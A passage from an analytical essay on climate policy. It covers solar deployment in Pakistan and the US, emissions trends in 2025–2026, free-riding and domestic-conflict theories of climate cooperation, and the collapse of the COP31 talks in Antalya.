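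Pakistan had pledged to get 60% of its energy from renewables, including dams, by 2030 if it received enough foreign help. The solar boom may bring that closer, but hardly any buyers can have had the pledge in mind. The boom is a clear case of unilateral deployment, though the state did little of it. It could happen only because panels were already cheap, which was partly due to the German customers who had paid for them when they were expensive.

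### What the American exit can show

The United States comes closest to an experiment, because it left the Paris Agreement while every other large emitter stayed. Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In July 2025 he signed a law ending the main tax credits for wind and solar power. Projects could still qualify if they started construction by 4 July 2026 or began operating by the end of 2027. Batteries kept their credits into the 2030s. The administration also delayed wind projects, especially offshore ones. It repealed emission standards for coal and gas plants and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on reviving coal, according to HeadTopics' *Global Fossil Fuel Emissions Projected to Fall 0.4 Percent in 2026* (2026).

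American developers kept building. They added about 27 GW of large solar farms in 2025, slightly less than the record 30 GW of 2024, while battery additions rose from about 10 GW to 15 GW. Early in 2026 they told the US Energy Information Administration that they planned to add 43 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries and 12 GW of wind that year. Some of those projects will have been delayed, as happens every year, but *The Iran War Unexpectedly Drove Down Carbon Emissions This Year* (Plumer 2026) reports that wind and solar power kept growing rapidly. Annual wind additions had already fallen to about 5 GW before Trump returned to office, when developers could still claim the full credits.

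American emissions rose in 2025, while the United States was still legally a party to the Paris Agreement, and were on course to fall in 2026, after it had left. This is the opposite of what we would expect if membership alone drove emissions cuts. bne IntelliNews' *Renewables top global energy growth for first time in 2025* puts the 2025 increase at 3.2%, or at least 131 Mt, more than a third of the worldwide rise of 394 Mt. A Chinese estimate in the Global Times is lower, at 2.4%.

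Gas prices and the weather explain most of these movements, so they are weak evidence about the effect of climate policy. In 2025 a cold winter increased demand for heating, and expensive gas led power companies to burn coal instead. Coal generation rose 13% and electricity demand 3%, while solar generation grew 28%. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists that estimates emissions each year, expects American emissions to fall by 1.3% in 2026, mainly because coal use has dropped back. The United States emits about 5 billion tonnes a year, so the fall would be about 65 million tonnes, roughly half the previous year's rise.

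Capacity additions are a better measure, but they respond slowly to policy. A large solar farm usually needs several years to get permits and a grid connection, so most projects finished in 2025 and 2026 began under Joe Biden. Plumer also notes that Trump's changes will take time to have an effect. Deadlines can even cause a temporary boom. If a developer planned to start one project in 2026 and another in 2027, the new law gave it a reason to start both before July 2026. Record construction would then be a response to the loss of federal support, and a slump would follow.

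State policies also kept up some of the demand. More than half the states have required power companies to buy a minimum share of renewable or clean electricity, and California and New York have their own climate laws. But Texas, whose leaders mostly oppose climate policy, is among the largest builders of solar farms and batteries. In 2005 it set a goal of 10 GW of renewable capacity by 2025 and reached it around 2010. Its developers now build because land is cheap, grid connections are quick and demand is rising.

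Trump's first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which took effect in November 2020, is in one respect a cleaner test, because the tax credits for wind and solar survived. Construction did not visibly slow. Developers added about 14 GW of wind power in 2020, then a record, as they hurried to qualify before the credits shrank. But the United States rejoined after less than four months, and investors may have expected that, so the episode can't show what a permanent exit would do.

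Losing the subsidies should matter more. In July 2025 the Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that the new law would cut additions of clean power capacity between 2025 and 2035 by more than half compared with the previous law. If that proves right, solar power was still too expensive in the United States to spread at full speed without subsidies. *Energy Transition Monitor 2026*, from the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of companies and researchers, likewise concludes that federal action has kept the American transition from accelerating but has not stopped it.

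### When does new solar power replace coal?

A new solar farm cuts emissions only if people burn less fossil fuel than before, or less than they otherwise would have. Suppose a country generates 100 units of electricity from coal. Demand grows by 10 units and new solar farms supply 8 of them, so coal power rises to 102. Without the new solar farms it would have reached 110, so they have avoided 8 units of coal power but displaced none of the original 100. If demand grows by only 3 units the next year and new solar farms again add 8, coal power falls to 97. Only the second year looks like a turning point, although the country added the same amount of solar in both.

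The world's electricity supply reached the second stage in 2025. *Low-carbon sources met all of 2025's electricity demand growth* (Aris, 2026) cites Ember data showing that generation grew by about 850 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh) and that solar and wind supplied nearly all of the increase. Gas generation rose slightly, while coal and oil generation fell. Overall, fossil-fuel generation fell slightly, though it still supplied more than half of all electricity, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

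Clean energy displaced little fossil fuel outside the power sector. Electricity is only part of energy use, and ETC estimates that clean electricity met about 40% of all new energy demand in 2025. Coal consumption rose by 0.4% and oil demand by 0.65 million barrels a day. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that emissions from power plants fell by 0.9% while total emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose by 0.7%. *Energy demand and decarbonization in 2025 and beyond* (2026), by researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the University of Sussex, says that renewables have so far mostly covered growing demand and have not displaced fossil fuels. It warns that data centres and air conditioning could undo the recent progress.

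Older evidence was less encouraging. In 2012 the sociologist Richard York published a study of most of the world's countries over fifty years. After allowing for income and other causes of demand, he found that each extra unit of non-fossil electricity went with a reduction of less than a tenth of a unit in fossil-fuel electricity. Most of that non-fossil power came from dams and nuclear plants, which governments often built because they expected demand to rise quickly. Solar power that is cheaper than coal may displace more of it.

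China now provides some evidence that clean energy reduces coal use and emissions. The IEA attributes the fall in Chinese emissions in 2025 to renewables, a decline in energy-intensive industry and slower growth in demand. Coal's share of Chinese power generation dropped to 49.7% in the first half of 2026, the first time it had been below half. In the third quarter, coal use fell by 3.3% and emissions by 3.1%, according to the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group in Helsinki. The group attributed the declines partly to mild weather and partly to better use of wind and solar power that grid operators had been wasting.

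The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) reports that India's energy emissions were flat in 2025, for the first time since the 1970s apart from the pandemic, but attributes much of this to an unusually strong monsoon. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) reports that India's emissions are projected to rise 4.4% in 2026, above the ten-year average of 3.5%, even though the country had already met its capacity target.

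Estimates of how much carbon dioxide clean energy avoids differ about twentyfold, because researchers compare actual emissions with different hypothetical scenarios. Deng and colleagues calculate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes in 2025. That figure must include old dams and nuclear plants, many of which started up before climate negotiations began, because generating all 850 TWh of that year's growth from coal would have released less than 1 billion tonnes. The IEA counts only clean technology installed since 2019. It estimates that this technology avoids about 3 billion tonnes a year, and that it avoided about 7% of the world's fossil fuel use in 2025. The Global Carbon Project counts only a single year's growth and gets about half a billion tonnes for 2026. None of these figures measures the effect of the Paris Agreement, because many of the plants would exist without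 it.

### The fall in emissions in 2026

The Global Carbon Project published its latest annual budget on 10 November 2026, during the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by 0.4%, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), which the budget's lead author Pierre Friedlingstein co-wrote, puts the change between a 1.5% fall and a 0.6% rise. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and other land-use changes, would reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

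A companion study in *Nature Climate Change*, led by Corinne Le Quéré of the University of East Anglia, compares the extra emissions that rising energy demand would have caused with those avoided by that year's growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles. The three technologies offset about two thirds of the increase. We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026) puts the avoided emissions at about 500 Mt, of which solar and wind account for 95%. Half of the avoided emissions were in China.

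These figures imply that rising demand alone would have added about 750 Mt. Clean energy cut that increase to about 250 Mt, so emissions should still have risen by more than 0.6%. Instead they are on course to fall by about 150 Mt, and other causes must explain the difference of about 400 Mt. The largest was probably the US-led war with Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for oil from the Persian Gulf, and drove up fuel prices. A cooler summer in China and the drop in American coal use will have accounted for some of the rest.

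The figures for oil support this reading. Oil produces roughly 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so a projected drop of 1.9% is about 230 Mt. If oil emissions had stayed level, total emissions would have risen slightly. Growth in electric vehicles avoided only about 25 Mt, and solar and wind farms mostly replace coal and gas, so clean energy can explain little of the drop in oil. Glen Peters, who co-wrote the budget, argues in La Nación's *Heat-trapping carbon pollution drops, but scientists cite the Iran war* (2026) that a structural decline would have brought oil emissions to a gradual peak, whereas they were rising and then suddenly fell. Before the war, analysts had expected total emissions to rise.

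Friedlingstein told We Demain that the war accounted for about half of the decline and renewables for part of the rest. If he meant half of the net fall, emissions would have dropped slightly even without the war, contrary to those forecasts. He may have meant half of all reductions, before subtracting any increases, which would fit the figures of about 500 Mt from clean energy and up to 400 Mt from the war.

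Le Quéré expects emissions to rebound when the oil crisis ends, as they did after the financial crisis and the pandemic, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). Her team projects that clean technology will offset 64% to 79% of the growth in emissions from energy demand through 2028, even if deployment speeds up, so emissions would keep rising slowly. Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute is more hopeful, telling La Nación that the spread of electric vehicles is permanent and that global emissions are at or near their peak. Evans (2026), a journalist at Carbon Brief, notes that the IEA, in its latest *World Energy Outlook*, also considers it possible that emissions peaked in 2025.

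The war has given importers another domestic reason to build clean energy. The IEA says the closure of the strait is speeding up electrification, and Evans observes that the agency now mentions electrification much more often, but not net zero. HeadTopics' *Global Fossil Fuel Emissions Set to Fall 0.4 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports that high oil prices have made renewables grow faster in emerging economies. The IEA expects the world to add almost 4,800 GW of renewable capacity between 2026 and 2031, 57% more than in the previous six years. But high prices also reward oil producers elsewhere, and the climate scientist Malte Meinshausen told La Nación that their windfall profits are paying for exploration outside the Middle East.

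### How the Paris Agreement may still have mattered

The Paris Agreement could have influenced this construction without requiring any particular solar farm, for example through long-term targets that governments write into national law. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that its climate law left too much of the emission cutting until after 2030. The law had adopted the Paris temperature goal, and the court used that goal to judge whether the planned cuts were fair to younger people. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 emission cut from 55% to 65% and moved the climate neutrality date from 2050 to 2045. The government later set a goal of 80% renewable electricity by 2030. The ruling came in an election year when the Greens were polling well, so politicians had other reasons to act. But without a treaty goal in the law, the court would have had a weaker basis for its ruling.

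In the United States, the pledge also came before the subsidies. Biden promised in April 2021 to halve emissions by 2030, and Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in August 2022. His officials needed the subsidies to make the pledge believable, but the senators whose votes decided the matter talked more about jobs, energy security and competition with China than about the pledge. The next government repealed much of the law.

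Pledges can also support clean energy through finance. Rich countries promised to provide and mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries from 2020, and first did so in 2022, two years late. The world is on course to invest about $2.2 trillion in clean energy, grids and efficiency in 2026, so this finance can explain only a small part of the total. It may matter more than its size suggests in countries where private lenders charge high interest. South Africa's 2021 agreement with a group of rich governments, worth $8.5 billion and mostly in loans, tied finance to closing coal plants. South Africa then kept some of those plants open longer because it was short of power.

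Investors may also have changed their expectations. The economists Manthos Delis, Kathrin de Greiff and Steven Ongena compared the interest rates that banks charged fossil-fuel companies with those they charged other borrowers. Before 2015, companies with large reserves in countries with strict climate policies paid no extra. Afterwards they paid slightly more, which suggests that banks had begun to account for the risk that those reserves would stay in the ground. Narita and Wagner thought a visible commitment could shift expectations in this way. But banks may have been reacting to cheaper solar power or to the fall in oil prices at about the same time.

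There is less evidence that reporting had an effect. Governments had to submit their first progress reports in a new common format by the end of 2024, too late to explain most of the construction so far. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory game, a review process led players to promise more but hardly increased their contributions.

Economists have tried to estimate the Kyoto Protocol's effect by comparing countries that had binding targets with countries that did not. One method, synthetic control, combines several countries without targets into a comparison group whose emissions closely matched those of a country with a target before the treaty. Any later difference between the two is the estimated effect. Nada Maamoun used a version of this method in 2019 and found that Kyoto had lowered members' emissions by about 7%, but Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler had used a similar method in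 2017 and found almost no effect. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr used a different method in 2012 and also estimated a cut of about 7% within members' borders. However, they found that members imported more goods made with fossil fuels elsewhere, which left their total carbon footprint unchanged.

The Paris Agreement is harder to study in this way because nearly every state joined at about the same time. The few that stayed out, such as Iran, Libya and Yemen, have economies too different from the members' to serve as a comparison. The American exit provides one case at most, and its effect will be hard to separate from that of the loss of tax credits.

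Analysts therefore often resort to comparing forecasts from before and after 2015. UNEP wrote in 2025 that expected warming had fallen from 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement to 2.8°C under current policies. The same year, the research groups Climate Central and World Weather Attribution said the world had been heading for 4°C of warming before Paris and would warm by 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges. They estimated that this difference would mean 57 fewer very hot days a year on average. Crediting the agreement with either improvement assumes that nothing else would have changed the forecast, but expected warming fell partly because forecasters had not foreseen how cheap solar power would become.

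## Does unilateral action show that free riding was not the obstacle?

Many governments have taxed carbon, subsidised solar power or closed coal plants without waiting for others to do the same. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, treat this as evidence that free riding is not what holds climate policy back. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If free riding governed climate policy, a government would do more when other governments did more, and less when they slackened.
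2. It would also do little until a treaty restrained free riders.
3. In fact, governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, and whether or not such a treaty exists.
4. Conflict within each country, between those who gain from climate policy and those who lose, can explain the same policies.
5. So there is little reason to treat free riding as the main obstacle.

Political scientists call this struggle between winners and losers distributive conflict. A coal company and a solar company in the same country will disagree about a carbon tax even if every other country already has one.

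Aklin and Mildenberger draw on quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites for their account of what governments have done. Some well-known episodes fit it. Finland, Norway and Sweden introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before the climate convention existed. After George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the European Union still opened a carbon market in 2005. Australia began charging large polluters for their emissions in July 2012 and stopped two years later, after voters had elected a government that opposed the charge. Other countries had not reduced their efforts during those two years, and China had opened its first trial carbon markets.

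But governments' climate policies also depended on what other countries did. In 1993 Sweden cut the carbon tax on its manufacturers to a quarter of the general rate, because they competed with foreign companies that paid no such tax. After the United States abandoned Kyoto, the protocol could hardly take effect without Japan and Russia, so they won easier terms, including generous credits for their forests.

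### Acting alone and still doing too little

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) argue in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* that standard models of collective action do not predict that countries will reciprocate each other's climate policies, or that they will fail to act without a treaty. If they are right, evidence that countries do not reciprocate, or that they act without a treaty, cannot show whether free riding matters.

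A hypothetical world of one billion people in three countries shows why. Each tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, spread evenly over the population. Each government sets a carbon price, a charge on every tonne emitted, equal to the damage that tonne does to its own people. Once a country has cut *a* tonnes per person, cutting the next tonne costs $50 × *a*. Each country cuts until that cost equals its carbon price.

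| Share of world population | Carbon price acting alone | Cut per person acting alone | Cut per person under a binding deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $60 | 1.2 tonnes | 2 tonnes |
| 30% | $30 | 0.6 tonnes | 2 tonnes |
| 10% | $10 | 0.2 tonnes | 2 tonnes |

All three countries act without a treaty, and together they cut emissions by 920 million tonnes. A binding deal with a carbon price of $100 everywhere would raise that to 2,000 million tonnes and leave every country better off. But the smallest country could then save $9.9 billion by going back to its old carbon price, and would suffer only $1.8 billion of extra damage. Every country in this example has a climate policy even though free riding is the only obstacle to cooperation.

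The countries don't reciprocate either. If the largest one stopped cutting, each tonne would still do $30 of damage in the middle country and $10 in the smallest, so neither would change its policy. Under Harstad's assumption of rising damage, both would cut slightly more to compensate, which is the opposite of reciprocity. States do respond to one another in the repeated game described earlier, but only because doing so sustains their agreement. Reciprocity is a remedy for free riding, so its absence may just mean that states haven't managed to apply it.

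Unilateral action therefore refutes only the strong claim that free riding stops states from acting at all. It doesn't show how much more states would have done under a binding deal.

Aklin and Mildenberger answered in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), and the title summarizes their position. They have a point about the burden of proof, because if a theory fits states that act, states that don't, and states that ignore one another, its supporters need to offer another prediction that could prove false.

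### A test based on population

The three-country example contains such a prediction, because a country with six times as many people sets a carbon price six times as high. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, showed that this holds for a wide range of cost and damage curves. If countries differ only in population and each government cares only about its own people, then:

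carbon price = population × damage avoided per person by cutting one more tonne

If governments cared about everyone in the world equally, population would make no difference. If countries can form a treaty, the prediction is that at most two will join, usually the two largest, and that they will raise their prices further above everyone else's.

Schmidt and colleagues then compared countries' actual carbon prices in 2020, averaged over all their emissions, with their shares of the world's population. They found no sign that more populous countries set higher prices, even after allowing for income per person, expected climate damage and other differences.

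Sweden shows how badly the simple theory can fail. It has about 0.13% of the world's people, so if a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, a government that counted only Swedish damage would charge about 13 cents a tonne. Sweden's general carbon tax was above $100 a tonne in 2020. The government introduced the tax as part of a reform that also cut income taxes, which made the carbon tax easier to accept.

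The test has weaknesses. Carbon prices are only one kind of climate policy, and the United States and China have relied more on subsidies, standards and state planning. China opened its national carbon market only in 2021. China and India each have about 18% of the world's people and no other country has much more than 4%, so the result depends heavily on those two countries. EU members share a carbon market, so a small member's carbon price partly reflects a joint decision.

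The test also assumes that governments care only about damage at home. If they gave damage abroad a quarter of the weight they give damage at home, Sweden would charge about $25 and China about $39, while the best price for the world would still be $100. Both countries would be free riding on a large scale, but the difference between them would be small enough that income, coal or party politics could hide it. The lack of a population effect is therefore good evidence that governments are not purely selfish, but much weaker evidence that they do not free ride.

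Schmidt and colleagues also cite Ulrike Kornek and others, who surveyed experts involved in the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The experts most often picked opposition from special interests, such as high-emission industries, as an important obstacle. Fewer rated free riding as very or extremely important than gave that rating to most other obstacles. These experts know the negotiations well, but the survey may understate free riding, since industry lobbying is easier to notice than a deal that nobody proposed because it would have collapsed.

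### Why the evidence fits both theories

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also setting limits for developing countries. The vote would have looked the same whether senators were refusing to cut emissions while other countries did nothing, as the free-riding explanation holds, or protecting coal miners. One of the two main sponsors, Robert Byrd, represented the coal state of West Virginia, and demanding limits for China and India was a respectable way to protect its miners.

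Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledge this problem. They argue that the more careful versions of the free-riding theory make the same predictions as theories of domestic conflict. Both predict weak policy overall, weaker policy in coal countries, and more action as clean energy gets cheaper. The two causes can also work together. A steel company may fight a carbon price because its foreign rivals don't pay one, so weak policy abroad can increase opposition to policy at home.

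Separating the theories requires a case in which only one of the proposed causes changes. Australia's repeal is fairly good evidence for domestic conflict, since its government changed while other countries' climate policies did not weaken. The opposite case would be a large country leaving an agreement while politics elsewhere stays the same. The remaining members should then do less if their cuts depended on that country's cuts. If they carry on as before, either domestic interests determine their policies or they were free riding all along, so only a clear weakening would do much to separate the theories.

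Border charges offer another test. The EU has begun to charge importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the emissions from making them. If industries opposed climate policy because they feared foreign competition, those protected by the charges should now resist it less than those still exposed. Schmidt and colleagues note that the right policy depends on what the obstacle is. Border charges make sense if countries are worried about their industries, and trade sanctions against states that refuse to cut emissions make sense if the problem is free riding.

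Researchers could also look at votes in parliaments. If lawmakers are calculating the national gain from free riding, members from coal districts and windy districts should vote similarly. If they are fighting over who pays, their votes should follow local jobs and campaign money.

### Do voters care what other countries do?

Governments might respond to foreign effort because their voters do. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for cutting emissions only if others did. Learning that other countries were doing too little hardly reduced support for action at home, but learning that they were doing more increased it. People were more supportive of enforcing cooperation by other means, such as economic sanctions.

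Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019), in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, surveyed about 3,000 people each in China and the United States. Respondents cared a lot about how much other countries would contribute to an agreement. But when the researchers gave randomly chosen groups different information about other countries' behaviour, learning that countries had failed to meet their commitments did not undermine support for the Paris Agreement.

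The largest of these studies, *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023), tests whether a country can win over foreign voters by promising to do more if their countries do. More than 120 countries have made pledges that depend partly on foreign aid or foreign action. The study's three experiments, run in October 2021, included more than 10,000 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, Britain, Germany, South Africa, India, China, Japan and Indonesia.

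The first experiment began by telling people that countries needed to cut emissions by an average of 30% by 2030, and asked what their own country should promise. Later it asked again, after describing another country's pledge. If someone had answered 40%, for example, the foreign pledge was one of these:

- 30%, whatever others do
- 30%, plus another 10% if others agree to the same
- 40%, whatever others do
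- 40%, plus another 10% if others agree to the same
- 50%, whatever others do

Compared with people who saw a foreign pledge equal to their own answer, only those who saw the unconditional 50% pledge wanted their country to do more, and the increase was slight. The conditional offer of an extra 10% didn't make people want their country to do more. It made little difference whether the foreign country seemed similar to their own.

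Aklin and colleagues conclude that the public cares less about what other countries do than most accounts assume. But people who saw the lower foreign pledge lowered their own answer. That looks like mild reciprocity, though they may simply have moved towards the number they had just read.

In another experiment, people chose between pairs of pledges for their own country. When the total cut was small, they preferred all of it to be unconditional. For large cuts, making the last 10% depend on other countries raised support by around 5 percentage points. So voters in most of these countries seem willing to do what they regard as their share without a deal, but begin to care what other countries do when asked for more. This fits the free-riding theory, in which cooperation matters for the cuts a country would not make alone.

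In the remaining experiment, participants chose which of two developing countries should get climate aid. A country that offered extra emissions cuts in return for aid got less support, unless it had also promised large cuts of its own. By bargaining this way, many developing countries may be putting off the voters who would fund the aid.

In surveys like this one, people choose a number without paying for it. Respondents read that cuts could be expensive but saw no price, and all of them read that 30% would keep the planet safe. The online samples left out people without internet access, and only English speakers took part in India. About 68% correctly answered a two-option question that tested whether they understood a conditional pledge. If everyone who didn't know guessed, only about 36% understood it. The main results still held among those who answered correctly.

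Other surveys have found more concern for reciprocity. In work that Aklin and colleagues review, Scandinavians attached importance to it while North Americans mostly did not, and people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States wanted other countries to act too, mainly out of fairness. Governments may also respond to what other countries do when voters don't. Sam Rowan found in 2022 that countries made more ambitious Paris pledges when their trading partners adopted more climate policies, but not when those partners pledged more. This counts against the claim that governments ignore one another, although the countries and their trading partners may both have been reacting to cheap solar panels.

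### Cheaper cuts or new allies

If free riding is the obstacle, cheap clean energy helps by lowering the cost of contributing, and a government should buy the cheapest panels available, whoever makes them. If domestic conflict is the obstacle, it matters a great deal who earns money from the panels. Suppose a coal company stands to lose $2 billion from a carbon price and solar companies stand to gain $200 million. The coal company will spend heavily to stop the carbon price, and the solar companies can't match that spending until cheap panels have made their industry ten times larger.

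The theories therefore have different implications for tariffs on Chinese panels. A tariff raises the cost of cutting emissions, which makes cooperation harder if free riding is the obstacle. But it may also lead to new domestic factories, which would give their owners, workers and local members of parliament a reason to defend climate policy.

In *Catalytic cooperation* (2018), the political scientist Thomas Hale gives a version of this argument that also covers relations between states. He thinks governments often fail to act mainly because they see too little reason to, rather than because they fear others will free ride. Early action can lower costs and create supporters, which makes it easier for other governments to act, or for the same government to do more a few years later. An agreement that encourages early movers could therefore achieve something even if it punished nobody.

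Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues (2015), in *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, therefore recommend that governments support clean industries first and regulate or tax carbon later, when those industries can help defend the policy. Economists usually prefer a carbon price from the start because it achieves the cheapest emissions cuts. But a carbon price spreads its benefits thinly and imposes visible losses on a few companies, whereas subsidies give a few companies and investors a great deal to protect (see Grist's account of the paper, *Want a global carbon price?*).

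California followed roughly this order. It set a renewable electricity standard in 2002 and passed a law to limit its total emissions in 2006. In 2010 two oil refiners funded much of the campaign for Proposition 23, a ballot measure that would have suspended the law until unemployment fell. Clean-technology investors helped fund the opposition, and about 62% of voters rejected the measure. The Nordic carbon taxes show that this order isn't essential, since those countries had hardly any wind or solar industry in 1991.

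Cheap clean energy can also divide the opponents of climate policy. Carmakers and steel companies used to side with coal and oil companies, but they can survive by changing how they produce. *The decarbonization bargain* describes such companies beginning to accept climate goals in return for public money for new equipment. According to *Building winning climate coalitions*, American climate campaigners designed policies to win over electricity companies and industrial unions, or at least keep them neutral. In both accounts, policy became possible because former opponents found a way to profit from it, though much of the evidence comes from cases where that worked.

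The Inflation Reduction Act, the American subsidy law of 2022, was a harder test. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), a think tank, recounts that American policymakers turned to industrial policy after Congress failed to adopt a carbon price in 2009, hoping that investment would build political support as well as infrastructure. Most of the new factory investment went to districts with Republican representatives, and in August 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leader not to repeal all the tax credits. Yet in July 2025 all but two House Republicans voted for the law that ended the main credits for wind and solar.

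Three years may have been too short for local investment to build political support, because many of the factories had not opened and their future workers had no jobs to defend yet. Credits for batteries and many domestic manufacturers survived, which suggests that organised beneficiaries had some influence. Still, party loyalty proved stronger than local investment, and this counts against the view that cheap technology creates its own political protection.

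Those who lose from the shift to clean energy also organise. Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale argued in 2021 that climate politics becomes a fight for survival once owners of coal mines and oil fields expect their assets to become worthless. Cheap solar power brings that moment closer, so it can harden opposition before weakening it, especially in countries that depend on fossil fuel exports and have few other industries.

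## Why did talks on fossil fuels stall when clean power was cheap?

Governments have found it much easier to agree on building clean energy than on giving up fossil fuels. In December 2023, at the COP28 UN climate conference in Dubai, they called for tripling the world's renewable power capacity by 2030 and for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). Unlike the renewables goal, the fossil fuel goal had no number, and its only date was 2050, for reaching net zero emissions.

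Since then, renewable construction has broken records, while many fossil fuel producers plan to expand production. The 2025 Production Gap Report, by the Stockholm Environment Institute and two other research groups, found that 17 of the 20 large producing countries it examined planned to increase output of at least one fossil fuel by 2030. Together, governments planned to produce more than twice as much fossil fuel that year as would be consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

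Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that governments in Glasgow in 2021 agreed to phase down coal power from plants without carbon capture and to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies. AP (2026) leaves this out when it says that only the Dubai talks, in thirty years of negotiations, produced a final agreement that named fossil fuels. Perhaps governments agreed to act on coal first because solar power competes with it directly, and because far fewer of them depend on coal exports than on oil.

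At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, Colombia led a coalition that wanted a plan to carry out the Dubai promise. Cyprus Mail's *COP30 heads into a final showdown* (2025) counted 82 countries in favour and 22 fossil fuel producers against. Saudi Arabia warned that the negotiations could collapse if they targeted the producers' industries. *COP30 wrap* (Hurley, Ainger and colleagues, 2025) reported that China and Russia also refused any new obligation. The final decision left out fossil fuels, and Brazil said it would write a plan on its own authority.

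### What happened in Antalya

COP31 opened in Antalya on 9 November 2026, with Türkiye presiding and Australia running the negotiations. The hosts wanted a cover decision, a non-binding statement of what governments had agreed overall. Mother Jones' *Global Climate Talks Fail Over Fossil Fuel Dispute* (2026) reports that the first draft mentioned fossil fuels six times and later drafts did not mention them at all. The last draft only recalled the Dubai agreement "in its entirety", according to Hindustan Times' *No deal*.

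On 22 November, almost 50 hours after the conference was due to end, the EU, Britain, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands and many others rejected that draft. Grist's *How COP31 became climate diplomacy's 'darkest moment'* reports that more than 90 states objected. The conference works by consensus, so it ended without a cover decision.

The objections came from several directions. This table draws mainly on Hindustan Times, Bloomberg's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026) and Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*:

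| Government or group | Main objections |
|---|---|
| Russia | Any mention of fossil fuels |
| Saudi Arabia | Stronger wording on leaving fossil fuels, or a text without carbon capture |
| European Union | A text that omitted fossil fuels and promoted carbon capture |
| Panama | Old promises repeated, and too much emphasis on carbon capture |
| India, for the Like-Minded Developing Countries | New global targets that ignored fairness, and silence about whose past emissions had used up the carbon budget |
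| African Group | No baseline for the promise to triple finance for adaptation |

Dinakar (2026) reports in *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks over fuel and climate finance* that India and China were still willing to accept the final draft.

Sources in the conference presidency told Hürriyet Daily News a different version of the last hours. They said Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and the EU then objected to trade provisions. The EU said it could not support a text that failed to acknowledge the role of fossil fuels in climate change. The presidency had a reason to spread the blame, and its sources may have meant only the indirect reference to Dubai. If they were right, trade as well as fossil fuel wording divided the EU and Saudi Arabia at the end.

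### The electrification goal

Türkiye's own priority was for electricity to supply 35% of the energy that consumers use by 2035, up from about 20% to 23% today, depending on the estimate. Electric cars, heat pumps and electric furnaces would replace machines that burn fuel directly.

This goal was not adopted because the final draft containing it failed, but governments could still support it voluntarily. allAfrica reports that 75 countries backed Türkiye's "35x35" initiative and around 80 backed a related Global Electrification Pledge. Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, said the countries behind the goal represented about half of the world economy, according to Dinakar. Grist puts the number of countries higher, at more than 130, probably because it counts those that wanted the goal in the negotiated text.

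The 35% goal is ambitious. Electricity's share was about 17% in 2010 and has risen by at most six percentage points in the decade and a half since. It would have to rise by at least twelve more in nine years. But no individual country has to reach 35%, and a country that supports the goal can do nothing without breaking any obligation.

The goal also doesn't require the electricity to be clean. An earlier draft tied it to tripling renewables and doubling the rate of energy-efficiency improvement, but the final one dropped that link, according to Down To Earth. About a third of the world's electricity comes from coal and a fifth from gas, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*. A country that charges its cars with coal power would import less oil but do little for the climate.

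That may be part of the goal's appeal. Türkiye's environment minister promoted it as a sensible response to the Iran war, and an oil importer could support it for domestic reasons alone. But Grist reports that fossil fuel producers fought the goal in the negotiations. India also objected, but because it did not want another target imposed from above.

### Why a cheaper substitute can harden opposition

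Colgan, Green and Hale's theory, introduced in the last section, explains such conflicts through the assets people own. Climate-forcing assets, such as coal mines and oil fields, cause warming. Climate-vulnerable assets, such as beach houses and fisheries, lose value because of it. Warming and climate policy keep changing the value of both, so their owners' political interests change too. A company that expects to lose a tenth of its value can bargain over compensation or a slower timetable, but one fighting for survival has little reason to compromise.

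A cheap substitute for fossil fuels benefits people who buy energy and harms those who own the fuel. Suppose an importer buys 50 million tonnes of coal a year at $100 a tonne from an exporter that mines it for $40. At first, replacing each tonne with solar power and batteries costs $130. An agreement to stop using coal would raise the importer's energy bill by $1.5 billion a year and eliminate the exporter's entire annual profit of $3 billion.

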